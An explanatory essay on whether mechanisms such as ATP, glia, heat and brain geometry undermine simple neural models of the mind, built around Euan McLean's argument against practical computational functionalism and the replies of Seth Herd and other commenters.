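# Whether many possibly relevant biological mechanisms undermine simple neural models of the mind

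## The question and the terms it is put in

A computer model of a brain usually represents its neurons, their connections and the signals that travel along them. It leaves out nearly everything else in the brain, including electric fields, the exact mix of channels in each cell's membrane, heat, salts and energy metabolism. Many neuroscientists would expect these omissions to matter little, at least for modelling the mind. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's Electric Fields* opens with the standard view that perception, memory and even consciousness are products of billions of neurons firing, then turns to a doubt about that view.

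The doubt concerns conscious experience, or what it is like to see, feel or think, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. The brain is living tissue, and nobody designed it to keep signalling separate from supply and maintenance. If some of the chemistry that simple neural models omit helps determine what a person feels, those models miss part of the mind, however many neurons they contain. Euan McLean (2024) pressed this doubt in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. One of the people who replied, Seth Herd, had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience and was not persuaded.

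### How a neuron signals

A neuron is a cell with branches. In the standard scheme, the dendrites and the cell body receive signals, and a fibre called the axon sends them on. *The anatomical problem posed by brain complexity and size* sets out this scheme and its exceptions. The cell's membrane separates two salty fluids. Pumps in the membrane use ATP, the molecule that carries chemical energy around the cell, to push sodium out and potassium in. Because charged atoms (ions) are distributed unequally between the two sides, there is a voltage across the membrane. The inside of a resting neuron is typically about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside.

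Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the cell membrane, and many open or close depending on the voltage across it. When incoming signals raise the voltage past a threshold, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. The inside of the cell becomes positive within about a millisecond. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. This brief all-or-nothing pulse is called a spike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* explains why spikes interest people who study experience. A visual neuron spikes when a suitable stimulus appears in its own region of space, so its spikes carry information about the stimulus.

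At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another cell. (Charles Sherrington named the synapse in 1897, according to *The dendritic spine story*.) The voltage change there lets calcium in, which triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other side. Some receptors open channels that raise the receiving cell's voltage, and others lower it. A neuron may have thousands of such inputs, and it spikes when their combined effect raises its voltage above the threshold.

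This sketch already includes much of the physics that a simple model omits. Salts set the voltage, ATP runs the pumps, heat jostles the channels open and shut, and an electric field from outside the cell adds a little to the voltage across its membrane. Everyone in the dispute accepts this, but they disagree about whether a model can keep the spikes, omit most of what produces them, and still include everything the mind depends on.

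### Models from simple to detailed

Modellers can stop at several levels of detail, and arguments about "simple" models go astray if it is unclear which level is meant.

The crudest is the artificial unit, the element of artificial neural networks. It takes input numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight that stands for the strength of a connection, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function:

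y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant that shifts the threshold. The unit does not model voltage or, in its basic form, time. At best, its output represents a neuron's firing rate.

An integrate-and-fire neuron has both. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = (E − V) + R·I

where E is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time the membrane takes to forget an input. Current pushes V up and leakage pulls it back towards E. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V by hand. So the model gives the timing of spikes, but nothing in the equation produces the spike itself.

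In a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron the spike comes out of the equations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952, from measurements on the giant axon of the squid, and it treats each kind of ion channel as a source of current. The sodium current, for instance, is

g·m³·h·(V − E)

in which g is the conductance with every channel open, E is now the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, and m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels' gates have opened. A similar term covers potassium, with a gating number n. Each of the gating numbers has its own equation, in which the voltage sets the speed of change. One patch of membrane therefore needs four changing quantities where the integrate-and-fire neuron needs one. Even so, the original equations describe the average behaviour of a large crowd of channels. No single channel appears in them.

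The models so far can all treat the whole neuron as one point. A many-compartment model divides the dendrites and axon into short segments, often hundreds of them, each with its own voltage and mix of channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments, so it matters where on the branches a signal arrives. Molecular simulation is more detailed still. It follows individual molecules as they diffuse, bind and react, and the most detailed simulations follow every atom.

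Each step down this ladder replaces a fixed number or an average with the process behind it, and takes more computation. A simple neural model keeps neurons, connections and signals but drops most of the physics and chemistry beneath them, so it sits near the top. Artificial units and integrate-and-fire neurons are clear cases. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron is a borderline case because it includes some ion channel physics but no energy supply, other cells or molecules.

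### The claim McLean set out to refute

Computational functionalism is the view that the activity of the mind is the execution of a program. That is McLean's wording in a later post, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*. The definition is too abstract to test against a brain, so the first post in the series, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, draws from it two claims that are more specific. "Theoretical" computational functionalism is the claim that a simulation of a brain, perfect down to the atoms, would cause that brain's conscious experience. No classical (non-quantum) computer on Earth could run such a simulation, so even if the claim were true, it would not help anyone hoping to copy a mind.

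The claim at issue, practical computational functionalism, is that if a classical computer simulated someone's brain, the simulation would produce the same experience that the brain does. The simulation captures the brain's dynamics only at some coarser level of description, fits on the surface of the Earth, and runs at least as fast as the brain.

This definition does not specify a level of detail. A network of spiking neurons would satisfy it, but so would a many-compartment model with some averaged chemistry added, provided that the computer fits on Earth and runs the simulation in real time. Showing that spikes alone are not enough would therefore not refute it. The definition also requires the "same" experience. A commenter called JBlack objected that an argument against perfectly replicating one brain's functioning is not an argument against conscious simulation in general. McLean answered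 that the target was the same experience, and left the question of whether a simulation could be conscious at all for later in the series.

If practical computational functionalism is true, McLean argues, there must be a program that is in effect the software of the brain, and it must meet three conditions:

1. Simplicity: a classical computer on the surface of the Earth can run it.
2. Causal closure: it predicts its own future without the lower-level details that it leaves out.
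3. Encoding: it contains all the details of the brain's conscious experience.

On McLean's figures, simplicity requires an Earth-bound machine to work well above the level of atoms, molecules and biophysics. A model that tracked only spikes would easily be simple enough, at around 10¹⁵ parameters. Encoding means that someone with a perfect theory of how brain states match experiences could read the experience off the program's state. If the state left open whether the subject was seeing red or green, there would be no reason to expect the simulation to see red. The conditions are in tension because a modeller who finds that the program is not closed can add the missing details, but each addition makes the program less simple.

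### Causal closure

Most of the dispute is about causal closure, which needs a more careful definition. Philosophers also use the phrase for the principle that nothing non-physical influences the physical world, but that is not its meaning here. An appendix to McLean's post defines a simulation as follows. Let s₁ be the exact physical state of a brain and s₂ the state it reaches later. Let a be an abstraction, a rule that turns each exact state into a coarser description, such as a list of the neurons now firing. A program P simulates the process, up to that abstraction, if it outputs a(s₂) whenever it receives a(s₁), for every possible starting state.

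Suppose two brains have exactly the same neurons firing but different amounts of ATP in their cells. A program given only the list of firing neurons will make the same prediction for both. If the difference in ATP makes the brains fire differently a moment later, no such program can be right about both, and the list of firing neurons is not causally closed.

A closed program can still take inputs from the world. After a commenter pointed out that algorithms can have inputs, McLean edited the post to allow them, including sensory signals or an average temperature, as long as they come through a narrow channel and don't bring in all of biophysics. A comment under McLean's later post gives an example. Suppose temperatures in the brain fluctuate between 38 and 39 °C. If the simulation still gets the important features right with the temperature fixed at 38.5 °C, it is closed with respect to those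 fluctuations. It is also closed if it needs a random number in that range, because any source of randomness will do. It is not closed if it goes badly wrong without the actual pattern of heat in the tissue.

The example is more lenient than the appendix. A simulation that substitutes its own random numbers will not reproduce the exact later state of a particular brain, and the formal definition makes no allowance for "important features". The lenient reading is surely the right one, since almost nothing meets the strict one. Charlie Steiner made this point in the comments with the example of a laptop whose faulty wiring affected its behaviour, though nobody would include the wiring in an abstract model of the machine. McLean agreed that perfect closure is impossible and that closure comes in degrees, as the other two conditions do. The claim then becomes that descriptions of the brain are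 less closed than one might naively expect. Rafael Harth, another commenter, suggested that 99.9% closure, and perhaps even 95%, would be enough for an abstraction to contain the relevant information about consciousness, but did not say what the percentages would measure.

A technical literature might supply a measure. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which McLean recommended in the thread without having read it, defines causal closure through intervention, meaning that setting the large-scale variables is enough to guarantee specific outcomes in others. For example, when a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. McLean's version concerns prediction, which Rosas and colleagues treat separately as informational closure. They proved the two equivalent, as the survey *Emergence*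 (2025) reports, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

### What McLean takes for granted

McLean assumes realism about experience, the view that for any physical process there is a fact about whether it has an experience, and which one. He also assumes materialism, meaning that a correct theory would map a system's physical properties to its experience or lack of it. And he treats experience as part of the mind, so a complete specification of the mind also specifies the experience. The encoding condition depends on all three assumptions. Someone who regards consciousness as a loose category, more like "healthy" than "has a mass of two kilograms", will find "the same experience" less definite than he does.

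### Two meanings of "neuron doctrine"

McLean's first candidate for the program of the mind is the idea that patterns of neuron spiking alone govern it, which he calls the neuron doctrine. He traces it to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, more than a century ago. But Cajal's doctrine was an anatomical claim that nervous tissue consists of separate cells. Some of his contemporaries, chiefly Camillo Golgi, thought it was one continuous net. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) recounts how electron microscopy later proved Cajal right, but also reports an exception in a comb jelly, where the neurons of one nerve net share a continuous membrane.

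Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which related the firing of single neurons to the sensations a subject feels, is a closer ancestor of McLean's doctrine. Barlow thought that understanding nervous function required looking at interactions between cells, and at nothing finer or coarser. In *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience*, Gold and Stoljar (1999) extended the name, with some admitted historical license, to the view that a successful theory of the mind will come from neuroscience alone. That view is compatible with every mechanism on McLean's list. Francis Crick, one of the adherents they quote, expected the explanation to involve nerve cells, other cells and "the molecules associated with them".

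Evidence for or against one of these doctrines may have no bearing on another. The comb jelly's fused net is an exception to Cajal's claim but isn't evidence about whether spikes suffice for a mind. A non-neuronal cell that alters the timing of spikes would count somewhat against McLean's version but not against Cajal's. Herd remarks in the thread that the neuron doctrine is almost universally accepted. That is plainly true of the claim that neurons are separate cells. It is less plainly true of the claim that spikes alone govern the mind, and Herd himself allows that some other mechanisms transmit relatively small amounts of information. From here on, "neuron doctrine" means McLean's version.

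McLean thinks so many mechanisms besides neural spikes might matter that at least one probably does, so a program simple enough to run on Earth would probably fail to reproduce a brain's conscious experience. Herd thinks most of these mechanisms only maintain or regulate the flow of information between neurons, and that even a rough simulation would have something very like an ordinary human experience. Two other commenters, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Steven Byrnes, also lean towards that conclusion.

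## The case that many possible mechanisms make a simple model doubtful

McLean concluded that probably no description of the brain is simple, closed and complete enough to serve as its software. Some of his reasons concern how brains evolved, and would hold even if nobody had found a mechanism that a spiking model misses. He then lists such mechanisms.

### Why evolution would not separate software from hardware

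Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one program, such as an operating system, can run on many machines without being rewritten for each. Brains don't need this separation. No brain has to download a program from another, and in McLean's view each runs only one program, the human mind. (He doesn't count learning as new software, just as a web browser is the same program whichever site it displays.) An animal would therefore have been no worse off if its mind depended on the particular details of its own tissue.

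Separation could also have benefits other than portability. A brain has to keep working through fever, hunger and lack of sleep, so a design that shielded its signalling from such changes would have had an advantage. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, quotes a related point from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living systems keep their functions steady under constant disturbance, so the patterns that matter may show up only in descriptions coarser than single cells or small circuits. Cao is less confident that material-independent descriptions of this kind exist.

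McLean's next reason is energy. Software that can run on any hardware needs general-purpose layers between the two, and those layers use power. He cites neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons and which can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors. But as Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* when listing the advantages of neuromorphic chips, some of them communicate internally by spikes. Simple neural models keep spikes, so the example supports McLean's case less than it seems to.

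Seth makes a stronger version of the energy argument. A digital computer continually corrects errors so that its 1s stay 1s, which is why the same software gives the same result on any machine and can still run after any one machine is gone. Seth calls this "immortal" computation, as opposed to "mortal" computation, which is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Error correction uses energy and brains use very little, so Seth infers that brains cannot perform immortal computation. That inference seems too quick, because the all-or-nothing spike already works a little like error correction. The membrane rebuilds the spike at full height as it travels along the axon.

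McLean's best evolutionary argument concerns how new mechanisms get built. A new mechanism uses whatever is already present, whether neural, chemical or physical, and later mechanisms come to depend on it. The philosopher William Wimsatt called the resulting tangle "generative entrenchment". McLean illustrates it with two programmers. Alice, who is well trained, writes each feature as a separate module, so she can change one without affecting the rest. Bob, an impatient recent graduate with a feature due tomorrow, makes the smallest set of changes that gets it working, mostly by adding lines inside existing functions. After many such rushes, his code is full of hidden dependencies. McLean thinks natural selection works like Bob. He adds in a footnote that the comparison understates the entanglement, because Bob should be building the hardware too, and would entangle the program with it. Harth,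 otherwise a critic of the post, agreed that this argument has some merit.

Blind selection can produce designs that no engineer would draw. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which imitates variation and selection, to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on where their components sat in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on room temperature. But Thompson also tried to remove the dependence on temperature by evolving chips in fridges set at different temperatures, and brains evolved under varying conditions too. Selection does not act against dependence on features of the tissue that never change, but a model can often represent such a feature with a fixed number. Dependence on features that fluctuate would break the model's causal closure, and selection would at least sometimes have worked against it.

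### The list, and the example of ATP

McLean thinks findings in neuroscience since Cajal's time also count against the neuron doctrine. He lists the precise paths of neurotransmitters, the densities of ion channels, temperature fluctuations, details of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood flow, the spread of ATP, spikes that neurons use to keep their own condition stable, and even bacteria and mitochondria, the structures in a cell that make most of its ATP. He refers readers to Cao and to Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) for more.

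He works through one item, ATP. A modeller would like to use its average concentration and ignore the fluctuations. That is safe only if the fluctuations make no important difference to firing, and in a passage McLean quotes from Cao he counts four ways in which they might:

1. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, produce waves of calcium that alter the activity of neurons. ATP carries these waves from cell to cell.
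2. Outside the cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking.
3. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that adjusts the effects of several neurotransmitters. It can change a neuron's response to the next stimulus in less than a second.
4. Cyclic AMP also helps to regulate how much calcium a neuron releases from its internal stores, with large and immediate effects on the release of neurotransmitter.

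McLean also finds a biological mechanism that affects experience. In mammals, adenosine seems to be a main cause of sleep pressure, the growing need to sleep that anyone feels after a long day awake.

Some of these routes are harder to model simply than others. Sleep pressure builds over hours, and a few slowly changing numbers might represent it well enough. Effects that take less than a second are harder to average away, especially if they differ from one synapse to the next. Two of the four routes involve cyclic AMP, so the four are not entirely separate. The quoted passage also gives no figure for how much ATP fluctuates in a healthy neuron, or for how much a fluctuation of that size changes the neuron's firing. Without those figures, the passage shows that an average could fail, but not that it does.

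Suppose a modeller adds ATP to be safe. The program must now track its concentration throughout the tissue, and perhaps the paths of trillions of neurotransmitter molecules too. But the speed at which ATP spreads depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and thermal fluctuations. Without these, the description of ATP is not causally closed, but each one the modeller adds has dependencies of its own, so the program grows again. McLean used this regress to answer a commenter who said he also had to show that any mechanism that matters would take a lot of computation to simulate. He replied that the amount of computation becomes large because the modeller has to keep including more. Cao remarks that it takes massive computation to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond.

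McLean does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and whether the regress continues depends on their size. If heat slightly changes the spread of ATP, and that change slightly alters firing, then heat has very little effect on firing by this route and the modeller can stop there. The regress continues down to the molecules only if small differences between them grow into large differences at higher levels, in ways that matter to the mind and that a random number could not replace.

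### Weak candidates in large numbers

Harth thought the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. He compared neuroscience to nutrition, where people with real degrees support almost any view, particularly one as non-committal as "this mechanism could maybe matter". He argued that leaving ATP out of a simulation might only remove a source of error, or might change a few isolated spikes while the brain's redundancy kept its overall function the same. Even if ATP did something useful, some extra code might do the same thing. In his view, an omitted mechanism undermines the neuron doctrine only if it plays a major computational role.

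McLean conceded that each candidate mechanism is tenuous by itself. He called his argument "hits-based" and said that there are so many candidates that the chance of at least one mattering in a relevant way is quite high. An investor who backs many risky companies similarly expects most to fail and hopes that one will pay for the rest. Whether the combined chance is high depends on how small the individual chances are and how independent the candidates are.

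The reply changes the argument. Generative entrenchment is a reason to think that nearly everything in the brain matters a little, because nearly everything connects with everything else. The hits-based argument needs only one mechanism on the list to matter, even if the rest don't. If someone showed that a model can safely use an average for ATP, that would seriously weaken the claim about entrenchment, since ATP is McLean's main example, but it would remove only one candidate from the long list behind the hits-based argument. This makes the hits-based argument hard to refute, but it also means that McLean can no longer point to a particular mechanism that a simple model needs.

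### Published arguments that the brain's levels are inseparable

The philosophers and neuroscientists who give McLean the most support argue that signalling is too closely bound to the rest of the brain's biology to be separated from it. Their argument does not depend on the number of candidate mechanisms.

Cao's subject is multiple realizability, the idea that systems with very different physical constitutions can have the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao replies that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. Many materials might work for a part with a single well-defined function. But because of how the brain evolved, its processes often handle information and metabolism at once, and far fewer materials could do both. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes.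 Seth explains that silicon replacements for neurons would therefore need to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Another example is astrocytes, which in fruit flies directly control startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals.

Of these writers, Cao comes closest to McLean's reasoning, because in her argument each additional function narrows the range of possible materials. But she treats the functions as constraints that apply together, not as unlikely possibilities of which one might turn out to be true.

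Cao's conclusion is also narrower than McLean's use of it. She explains in a footnote that she is concerned only with whether something else could realize the brain's functional organization. She takes no position on whether the same organization always brings the same conscious experience, and says her argument is compatible with the view that it does. McLean therefore needs the further premise that a simulation that loses some of the organization also loses or alters some of the experience. Cao's reservations apply mainly to the full set of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer functional properties matter there. If experience depended on a fairly small part of what the brain does, her argument would be much less of an obstacle to simulating it.

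Godfrey-Smith extends the argument to experience. He grants that a robot could genuinely perceive, learn and decide, if those words describe what it does in broad terms, but in finer detail it would be doing something different from a living thing. Living cells maintain themselves, control their boundaries and exchange signals as part of the same activity, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that some of this detail matters to cognition. For example, a neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly changes its pattern of firing. He regards this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning, whereas engineers design computers not to change through use, except where a program calls for it. That exception means a modeller could include at least some of this behaviour.

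Godfrey-Smith's main target is a pair of thought experiments by the philosopher David Chalmers. In one, silicon parts replace a person's neurons one by one, and each part does exactly what the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes, so Chalmers argues that it would be strange if their experience faded. He concludes that experience depends on functional organization and not on the material. Godfrey-Smith denies that the replacement could go as described. He argues that the new parts would work differently at some level of detail, so the person's inner workings and behaviour would both gradually change, and no one would have to believe that the experience stays the same.

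This is a good reply to Chalmers, but it mostly removes a reason for confidence in simple models. Godfrey-Smith claims only that there is no reason to think a computer of the usual kind could have experience relevantly like a human being's. He explicitly does not argue that it would have none. McLean goes further and concludes that practical computational functionalism is probably wrong.

Some of Godfrey-Smith's biology helps the case for simple models. Water molecules strike each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times per second, and cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He describes the result as a consistent upshot from "vast numbers of mostly meaningless changes". If most of the changes are meaningless, a model should be able to average many of them. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*,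 argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails to make sense of life's basis in physics, simple cognition's basis in life, or experience's basis in cognition and metabolism, which are its three aims. He attributes this failure to the nature and modularization of metabolism. If metabolism is modular, it may be easier to separate from signalling than Godfrey-Smith supposes.

Seth draws on both philosophers and adds a newer finding from Chintaluri and Vogels (2023). Some spikes seem to protect the neuron that fires them by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. This is a problem for models that include spikes but leave out metabolism, because they cannot predict when a neuron will fire for this reason. They might still represent such spikes as random background firing, but the finding does not show whether that would be good enough.

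Seth is more careful than McLean about causal closure. He says that engineers guarantee closure in a properly working computer, but that living systems may partly or wholly lack it. He suggests using measures such as those of Rosas and colleagues to find out how far neural activity can be described without its finer details. He concludes that the arguments make computational functionalism less plausible without disproving it. Seth also raises a separate doubt, that even an accurate simulation of a brain might have no experience, just as nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. That doubt would remain even if spikes alone were causally closed, so it isn't evidence that a simple model has left out a mechanism it needs.

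Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take this case furthest. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they summarize their view, which they call biological computationalism. They say that the brain computes, but that three features distinguish its computation from a digital computer's. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous processes such as ion flows shape each other. It is metabolically grounded, because limits on energy affect what the brain can represent and how it learns. And it is scale-inseparable, which means that no boundary divides the algorithm from the physical material that carries it out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a very strong version of this last claim, that processes from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms are so densely coupled that changing activity at one scale alters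 the entire computation.

McLean thinks that the program of the mind would probably be too complicated to run. Milinkovic and Aru think there is no single level of description at which to look for the program, because "the algorithm is the substrate". They still allow that a machine made of some other material might be conscious if its computation had the same three features.

Milinkovic gave some of the evidence in a talk, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. Like McLean, he argues that separate levels would use too much energy, so the brain reuses the same processes at several scales. Some neurons save energy on each spike by adjusting their potassium conductance instead of adding sodium channels to fire faster. Others never spike and instead pass on smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Non-spiking neurons are a clear exception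 to the idea that spikes alone govern the mind, but they do little to undermine simple models in general, because even the crude artificial unit has a smoothly varying output.

Since perfect closure is impossible anyway, scale-inseparability counts against simple models only if small-scale changes have large enough effects, of the right kind, to alter the mind. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about all three features. Milinkovic and Aru connect them with the unity of experience and its coherence over time, but have not fully established why they should be part of what consciousness is, when they might just be features of how biology happens to produce it.

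The neurologist Steven Novella presses this point about metabolism in the NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025). He accepts that the brain's computation is hybrid and scale-inseparable, and says that neuroscientists have thought so for decades. Gerald Edelman, for example, stressed that the brain is both hardware and software. But Novella thinks that metabolic grounding may be incidental. Limited energy helps explain why the brain works as it does, but an artificial system could have different limits, or none, and he doesn't see why that would affect whether it was conscious. He also thinks that a virtual brain would probably be conscious if a powerful enough computer simulated every aspect of brain function, including the way hardware and software are combined. That simulation would be far more detailed than McLean's practical claim allows, so the two need not disagree about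 simple models.

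## The case that most of these mechanisms only keep signals flowing

Herd answered the hits-based argument in the comments under McLean's post. He granted that one of the mechanisms might well seem likely to matter "if you look at them in the abstract", but he had considered many such proposals over his career and still largely believed the neuron doctrine. He thought that information transfer between neurons supports consciousness and that other mechanisms mostly enable or regulate it. He expected computers in about 2050 to be able to simulate all of this, so he was not proposing to simulate only spikes.

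Herd's main positive argument is that the amount of information in neurons, and the rate at which it changes, seem adequate to explain how much information experience contains and how fast experience changes. He gave no figures, but as a rough estimate, if each of the brain's about 10¹¹ neurons conveyed one bit per second, the total would be a hundred billion bits per second. It seems unlikely that anyone experiences more than that. Still, enough capacity only shows that neurons could carry the content of experience, and something else might actually carry it.

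Herd also replied to McLean's regress, in which each mechanism added to a model interacts with others. He argued that a modeller has to follow the regress only if all those interactions are necessary for consciousness at all, and not just for reproducing the exact dynamics of one person's consciousness. If they were, the brain would be highly unreliable, and people would lose consciousness when exposed to a magnetic field or when their electrolytes were out of balance. He concluded that whatever does more than maintain the flow of information takes relatively little computation to simulate.

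This is a good argument against the view that consciousness needs every interaction, but McLean needs only one mechanism to matter, and a mechanism may be necessary even if consciousness survives a disturbance to it. Herd and McLean are also addressing different questions, since Herd concedes that a rough simulation would not precisely reproduce anyone's experience, and McLean's claim is about reproducing the same experience. Hatfield-Dodds suggested that a simulation of him should differ from him no more than he differs from his usual self when very sleep-deprived. That standard is generous enough that a model might meet it even if it got adenosine badly wrong.

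Another commenter, Nate Showell, gave the counterexample that people can see single photons under some conditions, so molecular detail sometimes does affect what they experience. But a photon affects experience only because the eye amplifies its effect into a signal that neurons can pass on, and a simulation could treat the photon as sensory input. Herd thought the most reasonable doubt about the neuron doctrine concerned spikes in the dendrites. These use the same kinds of ion channel as other spikes, and he compared them to a few extra layers of simple neurons, which a modeller can add without molecular detail.

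### Brain shape and the neuron doctrine

When McLean asked for up-to-date reading in defence of the neuron doctrine, Herd knew of none. He thought nobody had bothered to write it, because no reputable neuroscientist had argued strongly against the doctrine. Harth disagreed and linked to *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, a 2023 Nature paper by James Pang and colleagues.

The paper treats the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, rather like a drum. A drum has natural patterns of vibration that depend on its shape, and so does any curved surface. In mathematical terms, each pattern ψ satisfies

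Δψ = −λψ

where Δ measures how ψ curves across the surface and a larger λ means a finer pattern. Pang's team calculated these patterns from a mesh of the cortical surface. They then added them together in varying amounts to reconstruct maps of brain activity from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Patterns based on shape did this better than patterns based on the wiring between regions. Across more than 10,000 maps of activity during tasks, the team found patterns that spread over the whole brain, with wavelengths above 60 millimetres.

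Harth took this as a challenge to the neuron doctrine, since the model uses no information about neurons and the brain's shape is something other than axons and dendrites. He also thought that digital computers could not emulate shape. Herd replied that they certainly can, and that the theory would make a brain simulation easier because it is a coarser approximation of what populations of neurons do. Harth proposed a bet on whether Pang would agree that it made simulation easier, and put the chance at about 30%.

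Herd was right about what the paper implies for simulation. The mesh is a list of numbers, and Pang's team used it on digital computers. The shape of an adult's cortex hardly changes from one moment to the next, so a model can treat it as fixed. The paper also doesn't attempt an emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Functional MRI is too coarse to show whether a model does that.

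Sina Mansour and colleagues argued in *Eigenmodes of the brain* (2024) that wiring patterns had explained brain activity less well than shape because of how Pang's team mapped the connections. With better maps, they found, wiring did about as well as shape. Harth had conceded that a paper by people with good credentials was weak evidence, and that the neuron doctrine is too poorly defined for anything to clearly contradict it.

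### What McLean would have to show

Harth's own objection to McLean, that an omitted mechanism matters only if it plays a major computational role, does not depend on that paper. In the discussion under *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, Byrnes gave an example of a role too small to matter. Suppose that, by chance, the neurons that represent bananas in his brain slightly affect those that represent the Red Army, and that every five years or so this makes him think of the Red Army after thinking of bananas. A simulation that omitted this connection would sometimes get his next thought wrong, but he would still regard the simulated mind as his own.

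The standard does not define "major". One workable reading is that a mechanism's role is major if the brain would lose something it does reliably when the mechanism is held at its average. It is reasonable to ask McLean to demonstrate such a role before we accept that practical computational functionalism is probably wrong. But someone about to replace their brain with a simulation would instead want evidence that leaving out each mechanism is safe.

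A commenter on McLean's later post argued from evolution that consciousness cannot depend on very many factors, because the chance of getting them all right would be vanishingly small. It also seems unlikely that a single mutation could produce a person who was intellectually normal but had no experience. If *Homo sapiens* is conscious and its ancestor *Homo erectus* was not, then a few changes in the brain made the difference, and ATP cannot be among them, because both species had it. If instead every animal with a nervous system is conscious, then whatever makes them conscious must be simple to describe, because nervous systems are so diverse that only something simple could be common to them all.

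The commenter added that consciousness survives a great deal of physical change. Ending it takes a hard blow to the head. People stay conscious over a fairly wide range of acidity, and often keep their cognitive abilities after surgeons remove half of the brain. Autism, depression and schizophrenia involve significant brain differences, but people with these conditions still have experiences.

These points make a long list of strict requirements implausible, but they don't show that spikes are what matters. ATP could be necessary for experience in both human species without explaining any difference between them, just as every fire needs oxygen but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't. And if all nervous systems are conscious because of some simple shared property, that property could be metabolic, as Godfrey-Smith's view would suggest. The argument is also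 about whether there is any experience, not what the experience is like. A person with schizophrenia is conscious, but may have very different experiences from someone without it.

### Regulating and constitutive mechanisms

Herd's case depends on distinguishing regulating mechanisms from constitutive ones. A regulating mechanism keeps neural signalling working or adjusts its overall level, without carrying the detailed content of the signals. A constitutive mechanism's detailed activity helps make up an experience.

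Researchers who study the brain events behind experience have had to make a similar distinction. In a common experiment, they show someone a stimulus so faint that the person sees it on some trials and misses it on others, and compare brain activity between the two. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack (2012), in *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness*, and Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, pointed out that the difference may include prerequisites, which help to bring the experience about, and consequences of the experience, as well as the experience itself.

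Aru and colleagues give examples of both prerequisites and consequences of experience. A magnetic pulse to the brain can make a person see a flash of light, and it is 15% more likely to do so at one phase of the brain's ten-per-second rhythm than at the opposite phase. That phase occurs before the pulse, when there is no flash to experience, so it can only be a prerequisite. The firing of certain neurons in the medial temporal lobe is a consequence, even though it closely matches the experience: they fire when a patient recognises a picture and stay silent when the patient doesn't. People who lose this part of the brain still have experiences from moment to moment but fail to form memories of them.

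*Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (de Graaf and Sack, 2014) defines a prerequisite more exactly. It calls the brain events that directly make up or produce an experience the substrate of that experience. If the substrate could somehow arise without the prerequisite, the experience would still occur unchanged. For example, suppose a device made every neuron in a brain fire exactly as it would have done, with a battery supplying the energy in place of ATP. If the experience stayed the same, ATP was only a prerequisite.

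Nobody can run that experiment, but the bigger problem is that people would disagree about what it showed. Herd would say the device preserves the substrate, because he thinks the substrate is neural signalling. Someone who thinks metabolism is part of the substrate would say the device has removed some of it. The definition clarifies this disagreement but doesn't settle which side is right. De Graaf and Sack also separate prerequisites that any experience needs from those specific to one kind of content, and warn that if the two interact, the line between prerequisite and substrate may become "somewhat arbitrary".

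Philosophers of science have a more practical way of identifying a mechanism's parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a worm that backs away when touched on the head. An experimenter can establish that a certain neuron is part of the mechanism by showing that blocking it disrupts the normal response to touch, that stimulating it makes the worm back away untouched, and that touching the worm makes the neuron respond. The activity has to be of the same kind and roughly the same strength in each experiment.

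A component can fail the test and still be part of a mechanism. A bicycle won't move without the bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, and Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a part even though no one can drive the bicycle by adjusting it. Much of the brain's chemistry may likewise be needed at all times without changing with what a person sees or thinks. Backup systems can also make a part fail the test, as when one kidney takes over from the other.

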